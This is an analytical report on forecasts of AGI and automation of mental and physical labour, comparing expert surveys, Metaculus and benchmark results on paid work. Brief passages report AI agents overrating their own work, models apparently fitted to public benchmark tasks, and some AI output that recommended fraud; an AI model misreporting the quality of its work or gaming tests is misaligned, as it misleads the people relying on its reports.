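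The eighth survey ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and asked about AGI in non-physical work only. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

It would be easy to read these figures as even odds of AGI by 2050. But the date applies only to the 80% of cases in which the panel recognises AGI before 2100 at all. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore

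0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, or 40%.

The same calculation gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. If the chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2058. These figures are approximate because they are products of the median answers to two questions, and those answers may have come from different people.

The experts were also forecasting a vote. An expert who believes that AI will meet the definition in 2035, but that colleagues will argue about judges and diplomats until 2042, should answer 2042. A panel could also be too easily impressed and declare AGI early, but delay seems more likely, because one occupation that still seems beyond AI is enough to justify voting no. This is another reason to think the panel would give an earlier date for 80% of mental labour than for AGI.

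Researchers in the 2023 survey gave HLMI better odds by 2050 than the panel gave AGI, even though HLMI should be harder to reach in nearly every respect, since it includes physical work and has a stricter limit on cost. They also answered two and a half years earlier, when AI was much weaker. The people and the questions both differed, and it isn't possible to say which difference mattered more. A ten-year gap between two surveys of this kind therefore doesn't show that opinion has changed.

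Asking the same people the same question more than once is a better way to track opinion. The institute did this by asking how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average expectation rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

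Superforecasters had started lower and moved further, which fits other evidence that they have been cautious about AI. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that they underestimated the previous 18 months of progress by more than AI experts did. They earned their title mostly by predicting political events, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites evidence that they stayed accurate at this for several years. However, skill at forecasting near-term political events may not carry over to forecasting technology in 2050.

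The two groups disagreed much more in 2022 about the risk of human extinction from AI. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise in which experts and superforecasters tried to change each other's minds, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI expert put it at 3%, according to Grace and colleagues. Those answers depend on how dangerous advanced AI would be as well as when it arrives, so they can't be turned into dates.

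### A forecast that the institute had to reword

In the panel's first survey, the institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in weeks. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post from November 2025, reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

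A reader objected in the comments that the experts had not given those probabilities. The institute had asked them to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. The average expert expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario.

An expert's forecast of the share of votes for "rapid" progress is compatible with almost any probability of rapid progress. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to overestimate it and vote for "rapid", would answer 23%. So would an expert who sees a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone votes for "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody does, because 23% is the probability-weighted average of the two outcomes.

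The panellists also had to choose the closest scenario. If AI in 2030 has transformed programming and research but still writes mediocre novels, "rapid" could win many votes without having fully come true. After the criticism, the institute revised its report to describe the result as the predicted share of panellists who would choose a scenario that matches some of the claims. The AGI question from 2026 avoids this flaw because panellists give the probability that more than half the panel will agree, though this is still the probability of a vote.

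Wording can have much larger effects on small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were far lower when people first saw examples of the odds of rare events. A forecast for 2050 between 20% and 80% can't move by anything like that factor, but the 17-year difference between the two formats of the HLMI question shows that the way a question is asked also affects professional AI researchers' answers.

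### Online forecasters expect it sooner

The earliest dates come from people who forecast AI as a hobby or as part of their work. Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit and revise forecasts. In 2020 the median date on its main AGI question was 2060, and by February 2026 it was 2031, according to *AGI Timelines* (2026), a newsletter article. The 2026 forecast gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive by about the end of 2027. A separate question with a lower bar, about "weakly general" AI, had a median of about 2027.

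The main question requires a system to pass demanding tests of conversation, knowledge and programming, and to control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions. The question about weakly general AI has no physical test. The main question's mental tests are also harder, so the four years between the two medians can't all be due to the physical test.

Assembling a model car is also a very small sample of physical labour. The parts are clean and boxed, and nobody is hurt if one breaks. A robot could pass this test and be useless at lifting a patient or finding a leak behind a wall. The mental tests are also narrow, though to a lesser degree, since a system could pass all of them and still be worse than a good accountant at the whole job. The narrowness of the tests probably explains much of why Metaculus users give a date 19 years earlier than the panel's experts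 do, even though only the Metaculus event requires a robot. People who choose to forecast AI on a website may also be more excited about it than the average expert.

A similar date comes from a survey about AI progress in 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its participants gave a median of 2030 for "HLMI". Grace and colleagues use the same abbreviation, but here it means AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, which leaves out physical work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* adds that 90% of the same participants expected HLMI by 2040. The researchers whose median was 2047 were a different group forecasting a different event, so the 17-year gap doesn't show that forecasts have moved earlier.

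Grace and colleagues list several earlier estimates, from forecasters outside academia, of when AGI or something close to it will arrive. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, had a median of 2043 in 2023, when the Metaculus median was 2039. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, gave 2040 in 2022, and the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky gave 2060 in 2021. The same list includes dates from formal models. These models make a forecast's assumptions easier to inspect, but their dates still range from 2052, based on how much computation brains use, to after the year 3000, based on how often researchers have fundamental insights.

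### Dates for physical work

Forecasters have studied physical labour far less. The best-known dates are for single tasks in the 2023 survey. The researchers surveyed gave at least even odds that within ten years a robot could fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop employee. They gave the same odds for a robot that could assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, and for a two-legged robot that could beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets. They did not expect a robot that could install the electrical wiring in a new house without help until 2040.

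These dates refer only to capability. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year of deciding to try, whatever the cost.

The researchers also expected AI to manage the wiring before some mental tasks. They thought it would take 22 years, until 2045, for AI to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals. AI has since managed the mathematics before the wiring. In 2023, AI specialists evidently didn't assume that machines would master the hardest mental work before skilled manual work, which is another reason not to treat the gap between HLMI and FAOL as their estimate of how far physical work will lag behind mental work.

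One survey did ask about shares of physical work, though the work was unpaid. In *The future(s) of unpaid work*, Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked experts how much of the time people spend on domestic tasks could be automated. Their average answer was 39% within ten years, only about half of the 80% threshold. These tasks overlap with the paid work of cleaners and carers. Japanese men were notably more pessimistic than the other experts, which Lehdonvirta and colleagues attribute to how unequally Japanese couples divide housework. If that is right, experts' forecasts about robots partly reflect how housework is divided in their own homes.

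Professional forecasters who work with Metaculus disagree about how robots will affect manual jobs. In *Laborers and Movers*, the site's page of employment forecasts for jobs such as loading and carrying, one calls humanoid robots experimental because they are slow, expensive and clumsy, but sees almost unlimited potential once the technology matures. Another expects effects in the near term. A third points out that replacing seven million workers would take a very large number of robots, however good each one was.

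Answers to the general questions set a minimum probability for reaching the physical threshold by a given date. HLMI requires machines to do every physical task, so they must pass 80% of physical labour by the time they reach HLMI. Researchers who gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 should therefore give the physical threshold at least the same chance by then, provided that science isn't disrupted. By the same reasoning, the FAOL forecast implies a minimum of only about 17% by 2050. The difference between these minimums comes entirely from the unexplained gap between answers to the two questions. The AGI forecast sets no minimum for physical labour, because a system could meet the panel's definition without being able to handle objects.

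The table lists the main forecasts by the date on which each group answered.

| Group | Date asked | Event | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | A robot can wire a new house | 2040 |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | HLMI: machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | FAOL: machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
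| Survey participants (AI Futures Project) | For 2025 | AI is better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Metaculus users (*AGI Timelines*) | February 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | About 2027 |
| Metaculus users (*AGI Timelines*) | February 2026 | General AI, including the model-car test | 2031 |
| Panel's experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, for non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
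| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, for non-physical work | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

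## How well have such forecasts done so far?

Researchers have been predicting human-level machines since the 1950s, so the deadlines for the earliest forecasts have long passed. The most famous is by Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, who wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020), like most accounts, dates the remark to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many early AI forecasts, dates it to 1960. Simon's deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, when computers could do only a small part of the work people did.

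Simon had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, and the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 could do nothing except play chess. According to a history of the field that Muehlhauser quotes, the first AI researchers had believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would understand the core of human intelligence. Many early researchers also expected to find out within a few years how people think, so that they could build machines that think the same way.

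In a less well-known part of the same passage, Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage over them, including manual work in rough surroundings and service work that depends on meeting customers face to face. He therefore distinguished between what machines could do and what employers would use them for, and he expected some physical work to be among the last to be automated. Many forecasters still expect that order, although his date was wrong by at least 40 years.

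Other early forecasters kept pushing their dates back. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a machine able to set off explosive growth in science would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his estimate to about 1994.

But the field as a whole was less optimistic than its famous quotations suggest. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. Some 27% said within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. No computer had reached that level by 2022, so the largest group was right. Some of the quotations are also doubtful. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it.

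### The 2016 survey, ten years on

A fairer test is a set of forecasts that researchers made together. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives the answers of 352 machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016. This was the first of the three surveys that produced the dates for HLMI and FAOL. The researchers also forecast dates for 32 narrower tasks and several occupations. The table compares the best-known of these forecasts, and those for two robot tasks, with what had happened by December 2026.

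| Milestone | Even odds by | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Late |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | About on time |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | Late |
| Write a school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | About three years early |
| Drive a truck (whole occupation) | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Work in retail (whole occupation) | 2031 | Not yet due |
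| Write a bestselling book | 2049 | Not yet due |
| Work as a surgeon (whole occupation) | 2053 | Not yet due |
| Do publishable research in mathematics | About 2060 | Decades early, at least for proofs |

Some of these verdicts depend on judgement. Levermore (2023) and the writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, scored the survey separately, and both found that translation still fell short in early 2023. Language models have since passed that fairly low bar, probably by 2024. The essay forecast was three years too late if one uses the published date of 2026, which combines two versions of the question. Alexander used only the answers of people who were asked to name a year. Their median was 2023, which he judged exactly right.

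The forecast about writing a bestseller is hard to score even in principle, because the task is to write a book "good enough" to make the *New York Times* bestseller list. A novel might qualify without making the list if readers avoided it because a machine wrote it.

In mathematics, the task was to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems fit for top journals, and to come up with those theorems too. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model, Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps that he did not yet fully understand. The University of Michigan's *Scientific Challenge Atlas* describes an AI effort that resolved 9 of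 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. A strict judge could therefore say that AI hasn't met the full milestone. But even if AI takes another ten years to meet it, the forecast of 2060 will have been more than 20 years too late.

The survey's published dates for automating four whole occupations have not yet arrived, but one can already score part of those forecasts. Some respondents gave the probability that each occupation would be fully automatable within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists their median answers as 50% for truck drivers, 30% for retail salespeople, 5% for surgeons and 0% for AI researchers. These add up to 0.85, so they expected about one of the four. On a strict reading none has happened, which is well within the range of chance. Researchers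 who had studied in Asia put even odds on retail by 2026, ten years before those who had studied in North America, and they appear to have been wrong.

### Did mental milestones come early and physical ones late?

The table suggests that they did, but the full list of tasks fits that pattern less well. Levermore concluded that by early 2023 AI had moved faster than expected in writing text and code, and slower in robotics and in playing games, even though games are mental tasks. The researchers had expected AI to beat the best players of Angry Birds, a game about knocking down blocks with a catapult, by 2019, but it still hadn't in 2023. One reason may be that no leading laboratory tried very hard. The forecasts were about what laboratories *could* do, but scorers can only see what laboratories have done in public.

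Only three of the 32 tasks in the comparison needed a robot, and one of those, a five-kilometre race against the fastest human runners, isn't due until 2028. The other two were late. If each task were equally likely to be achieved early or late, both would be late a quarter of the time, so these results are weak evidence that physical work lags behind expectations.

A better-supported conclusion is that researchers were good at predicting how much AI would achieve and poor at predicting which things. Levermore judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones by February 2023, when the researchers had expected about nine. He also calculated their Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy:

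Brier score = average of (p − o)²

The score is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Their score would have been worse if all their dates had been 1.5 times more distant or 1.5 times nearer.

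That is less impressive than it sounds, because a forecaster who gave all 32 tasks the same 31% chance would have scored (10/32) × (22/32) ≈ 0.21 without knowing anything about how the tasks differ. Choosing 31% requires hindsight, but a forecaster who used the researchers' own expected total of nine tasks would have scored almost the same. Levermore's method rounded many of the researchers' probabilities down, though, so they may have known more about individual tasks than their score suggests.

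### The same questions six years later

Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and the forecasts were much worse. By Alexander's count, the 2016 group had been too early on six milestones and too late on six. For the 2022 group, AI reached nine milestones earlier than forecast and none later. Respondents had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some milestones had already been met before the survey. For example, an AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected this in 2027. About three months after the survey, ChatGPT met five more milestones that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

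Alexander suspects that many respondents feel that a task is moderately hard and translate this into "five to ten years", whatever the year is, rather than estimating a date. If so, the 2016 group did well partly because moderately hard tasks happened to take about that long. The evidence for his explanation is mixed. Between the two surveys, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years later if respondents always placed it the same number of years away, and not at all if they had a fixed date in mind.

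Most of the nine errors came from not foreseeing how much language models could do once companies made them large and trained them to answer questions. Anyone who missed that in 2022 was bound to get many questions wrong at once, so I would not count the errors as nine separate failures. The same oversight probably explains part of the earlier record too. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), experts in 2021 badly underestimated progress on a mathematics test and a general knowledge test that are now easy for language models.

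### The Millennium Prize forecast

Forecasters were surprised again even after they had seen what language models could do. In August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). It happened in the autumn of 2026, with Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Software checked the proof line by line, and the community that maintains the software certified the proof a day after its release.

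A quarter of the experts gave at least even odds by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Those with high forecasts cited AI's rapid improvement in mathematics competitions and how easy proofs are to check. Many with low forecasts thought that language models only recombine known techniques and that a problem of this kind needs deep new concepts. That argument was reasonable in 2025, because AI's new results at the time would have been easy for leading mathematicians, but it failed within about 14 months.

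The forecast was low partly because of the prize rules, though. The question required the Clay institute to recognise the solution, which it does only after publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gave a 2% chance by 2027, almost entirely because of that wait, and 40% by 2030. The Clay institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize, and its president says the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). So AI has done what the question was about, but the forecasting question is still unresolved. The experts who gave 20% may have been less wrong about AI than they seem.

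Another forecast from 2025 had no such delay built in. Only 23% of the panel's experts expected AI to master FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier.

### Good at benchmarks, worse at consequences

Forecasts one year ahead have generally been better, at least for test scores. Epoch AI reviewed predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers.

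| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

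The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which it did. Their revenue forecast was the most striking error, because they already expected AI to advance quickly. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that an up-to-date figure would have raised a typical optimistic forecast only to about $19 billion.

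One year of accurate benchmark forecasts doesn't show whether human-level AI is more likely to arrive in 2030, the forecasters' median date, or later. AI Futures Project, which helped run the survey, notes that this accuracy would naively suggest 2030, but people who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks just as well. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still expect human-level AI decades apart, because they disagree about how much those scores matter for real work.

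The expert panel was too cautious about a benchmark in 2026. In April and May, its members forecast METR's 80% time horizon for the end of the year. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the best AI completes 80% of the time. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by December, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported. Most of the progress that the experts expected in eight months appeared in less than three weeks.

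Forecasts of the same measure have also predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in April 2025, included a curve that had the measure reaching four hours by the end of that year. In August, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 25 minutes, and a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) wrote that the curve now looked very unlikely. By April 2026, the best model had reached only 1.5 hours.

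Longer time horizons on benchmarks may not carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on its staff's use of AI to argue that the length of real tasks AI could do grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from benchmarks implied. Such forecasts are also becoming harder to score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that new models' capabilities are getting harder to measure.

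### From next year to 2050

Almost all carefully scored forecasts looked ahead ten years or less. Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over a few years also do so over decades. Testing forecasts 24 years ahead requires predictions from 2002 or earlier. Most of the well-known ones come from the small group that included Simon and Good, who predicted dates that were far too early. Recent forecasts about mental work have more often been too late, so the record doesn't offer a single correction for every date.

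AI may also be harder to forecast than most subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule on both sets, but their advantage was about 30% smaller on the AI questions. That may only mean the AI questions were harder.

People write forecasting questions about things they can define and check, such as a proof or a test score, and AI companies can train their systems on those same things. Nobody has scored a forecast of the share of accountancy or nursing that machines can do. Success on checkable tasks therefore probably makes machines look closer to doing 80% of mental labour than they are, even when forecasters underestimated that success.

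Forecasters also have incentives to skew their dates. Company leaders raise money by promising fast progress. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said in December 2024 that AI would probably surpass any single human by the end of 2025. Academics have more to lose from looking gullible. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because the failure of early forecasts had embarrassed the field. But people with something to gain can still be right. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company was within about a year and a half of solving a Millennium problem. Mayland relied heavily on that remark. Another company solved one first, a few months after Hassabis's date, but anyone who dismissed his remark as marketing made a worse forecast.

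For mental labour, I think the recent errors suggest that the panel's median of 2050 for AGI is more likely too late than too early. They are much weaker evidence about physical labour, where only a few robot tasks and some ten-year odds on occupations have been scored. Better tests will come in 2027, which is the survey's date for truck drivers. The panel's median expert also expects driverless cars to provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips that year, up from 0.27% at the end of 2024.

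## How much mental labour can AI already do?

The best evidence on AI at mental labour comes from tests based on real paid work, and results vary widely between tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched or beat experienced professionals on 85% of the tasks in one test and on 6% of the projects in another. Neither figure is the share of mental labour that AI can do, and the reasons they differ matter more for the 80% threshold than either figure does.

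### Three tests built from paid work

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports the test that covers the most occupations, though it uses the shortest tasks. It draws on tasks from the O*NET list in which a language model could save a worker at least 10% of the time. The test includes 12,078 realistic examples of 6,648 such tasks, most of which would take a person between one and ten hours. Five language models from a pool of 41 attempted each example. People who had done that kind of work then rated the answers from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would view them. A 7 means the answer is just good enough to use without edits, an 8 means it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better.

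Across all the models, including small and old ones, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% at least 8, and 27% scored 9. The leading models did better. Counting a score of at least 7 as a success, their success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Even the newest of these leading models are now more than a year old.

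OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI's work with that of professionals. It covers 44 mainly digital occupations that account for a large share of American wages, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and concierges. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. For 220 of these, other members of the same occupation compared the AI's version with the professional's without being told which was which. The best model in the first round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. GPT-5.5 later reached 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*.

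That score probably overstates the model's ability. The 220 tasks are public, so AI companies can train their systems on them or on similar ones. Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with tasks written by experts, has extended GDPval with private tasks. All five models it lists score between 13 and 27 percentage points lower on the extended version. The new tasks may simply be harder, and Mercor does not explain its scoring. But Claude Fable 5 has the lowest score of the five on the public tasks and the highest on the extended set, which suggests that some of the other models were better adapted to the public tasks than to the work those tasks represent.

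The hardest of the three tests is the Remote Labor Index, which consists of 240 freelance projects. An AI completes a project only if a reasonable client would accept its work in place of the professional's. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. At the test's launch in 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists the early agents' failures, such as childlike drawings, videos that stopped too soon, files that would not open, and a house whose design changed from one view to the next. Scale Labs' latest scores are 21.25% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.83% for GPT-6 Astra, a difference of one project.

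Some of that rise comes from better tools and bigger budgets. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, newer models get a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. Their budget is $50 to $150 per project, compared with $30 at launch. Testing models this way is a fair measure of what AI can do now, but it makes the improvement in the models themselves look larger than it was.

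The table compares three recent models on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. The GDPval score for GPT-5.5 comes from OpenAI and the other two from Mercor.

| Model | GDPval, public tasks | GDPval, Mercor's extended set | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | Not listed | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 15.8% |

### Why the scores differ so much

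The obvious explanation is that freelance projects take longer, but length seems to matter less than one would expect. Mertens and colleagues fitted a curve to their ratings:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀ T))

T is the time in minutes that a person would need. The formula gives 63% for a one-hour task and 57% for a ten-hour task. In the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects got longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they still can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. GDPval is the exception, with success highest on tasks of under two hours and falling steadily after that.

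When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their instructions to 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what it needed. But differences in context can't explain much of the gap between the two tests, because the freelance projects also come with a full brief and all the necessary files. Both tests probably overstate how well AI does on work that involves finding out what is wanted.

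The required standard makes a bigger difference. In the ratings by Mertens and colleagues, raising the bar from "just good enough" to "better than an average worker" cut the success rate for the same answers from 60% to 27%. Similarly, in GDPval, by Patwardhan and colleagues, GPT-5 had a win rate of about 39% against professionals, but further experts rated only about 29% of its losing work as unfit for use. So about 82% of all its work was usable (1 − 0.61 × 0.29), even though the professional's version was usually better.

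The tests also differ in how many things a model must get right in a single task. One of the freelance projects requires a floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it used an image generator to make it, and the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and unfinished. Anyone judging only the picture would have passed the project. In the test by Mertens and colleagues, each task requires only a single written answer.

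The most important difference between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index is probably the kind of work they include. GDPval is largely documents, spreadsheets and slides. The Remote Labor Index has much more design, video, audio and architecture, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to go beyond the software, research and writing that made up most earlier tests. AI is far better at those earlier kinds of work. Scale Labs reports that the best model scores 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a test of long programming tasks. The low scores on freelance projects therefore mainly show that AI is still poor at using programs designed for people to make things that have to look or sound right. That is a real gap, but animation and product design make up only a small part of the world's mental labour.

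### Reliability

A model that can do a task may not do it correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and closely related versions of the same question. They could solve every group of questions on at least one try, so the failures came from inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

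These figures understate the models' reliability on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. Models that misread pictures will have trouble with floor plans and product designs, which fits their low scores on freelance projects.

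Small error rates matter most when a job consists of many steps that all have to be right. If each step succeeds with probability p, and errors are independent of each other, the probability of getting through n steps is

P = pⁿ.

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without an error. To raise that chance to 80%, it would need to get each step right about 99.8% of the time, or make about one error in every 450 steps.

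People make errors too, and long projects succeed because someone notices the errors and fixes them. If c is the share of errors that get caught and repaired, the formula becomes

P = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)]ⁿ.

If the success rate per step is still 99%, catching four out of five errors raises the chance of overall success from 37% to 82%, and catching nine out of ten raises it to 90%. Better checking can therefore help a long project as much as a large improvement in the underlying model.

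The simple version of the formula clearly fits the tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied poorly. If a ten-hour task were ten one-hour tasks in a row, each with a 63% chance of success, AI would complete about 1% of ten-hour tasks, but the actual rate is 57%. Perhaps the longer tasks don't contain more steps that depend on each other, or the models correct some of their own mistakes, or the raters forgive small ones. Software tasks seem to fit the formula better, since success in METR's tests falls steeply as tasks get longer.

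AI is better at catching errors that are easy to see. The Center for AI Safety had a second AI agent criticise each freelance project as a demanding client would, and the first agent revise it until the critic approved it. This improved the results, partly because agents tend to overrate their own work. But AI critics have some of the same weaknesses as AI workers. The center also built an AI judge and adjusted it until it passed about as many of the older models' projects as human judges did. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, although people had passed only 6.25%. People had therefore rejected at least 65% of the projects it passed.

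Using people as the checkers works better, but it is expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time needed when a professional tries AI first and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = AI's time + checking time + (1 − w) × professional's time

On average, a task took a professional 404 minutes, and checking the AI's output took 109 minutes. With GPT-5's win rate (w) of 39%, the expected time is about 360 minutes, a saving of only 11%, even though the model finished about 90 times faster than the professional. If the win rate rose to 85% and nothing else changed, the expected time would fall to about 174 minutes, with well over half of that spent on checking.

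The calculation also leaves out the cost of rare disasters. The experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing work, or nearly 2% of everything it produced, as catastrophic, for example because it contained a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. A human professional who did this once in every 50 or so assignments would soon lose their job, even if the rest of their work was good.

### Learning on the job

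Many people who accept these test results still doubt that AI is close to doing most mental labour, because jobs involve more than well-described tasks. A new lawyer spends months finding out which clients want bad news by telephone, which colleague really makes the decisions, and why the firm abandoned a policy that seemed sensible five years ago. Most of this is never written down. The lawyer learns it and gets better at the job, whereas a language model normally doesn't change after its training ends, so it has to be told again.

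GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both exclude work that involves dealing with other people, and GDPval also excludes tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach. For the same reason, Brand and Burnham conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that even high scores would not mean that AI could take over whole digital professions.

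The best evidence that AI agents can keep errors from piling up from step to step comes from very large projects they completed in 2026. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner describes how Claude moved Bun, a widely used programming tool with about 535,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. According to Engineer's Codex, GitHub rebuilt the software behind its coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of new code in about three and a half months. One engineer, with a team in support, drove most of the work and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

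These projects are strong evidence against the worry about reliability, but weaker evidence against the worry about learning on the job. When programmers rewrite existing software, the old program already defines what the new one should do, and they can find many mistakes by running the two side by side. The agents could read most of the knowledge they needed in the code. People had also made the decisions that required the most judgement, such as whether a rewrite was worth doing. Few managers or social workers have anything like the old program to check their work against.

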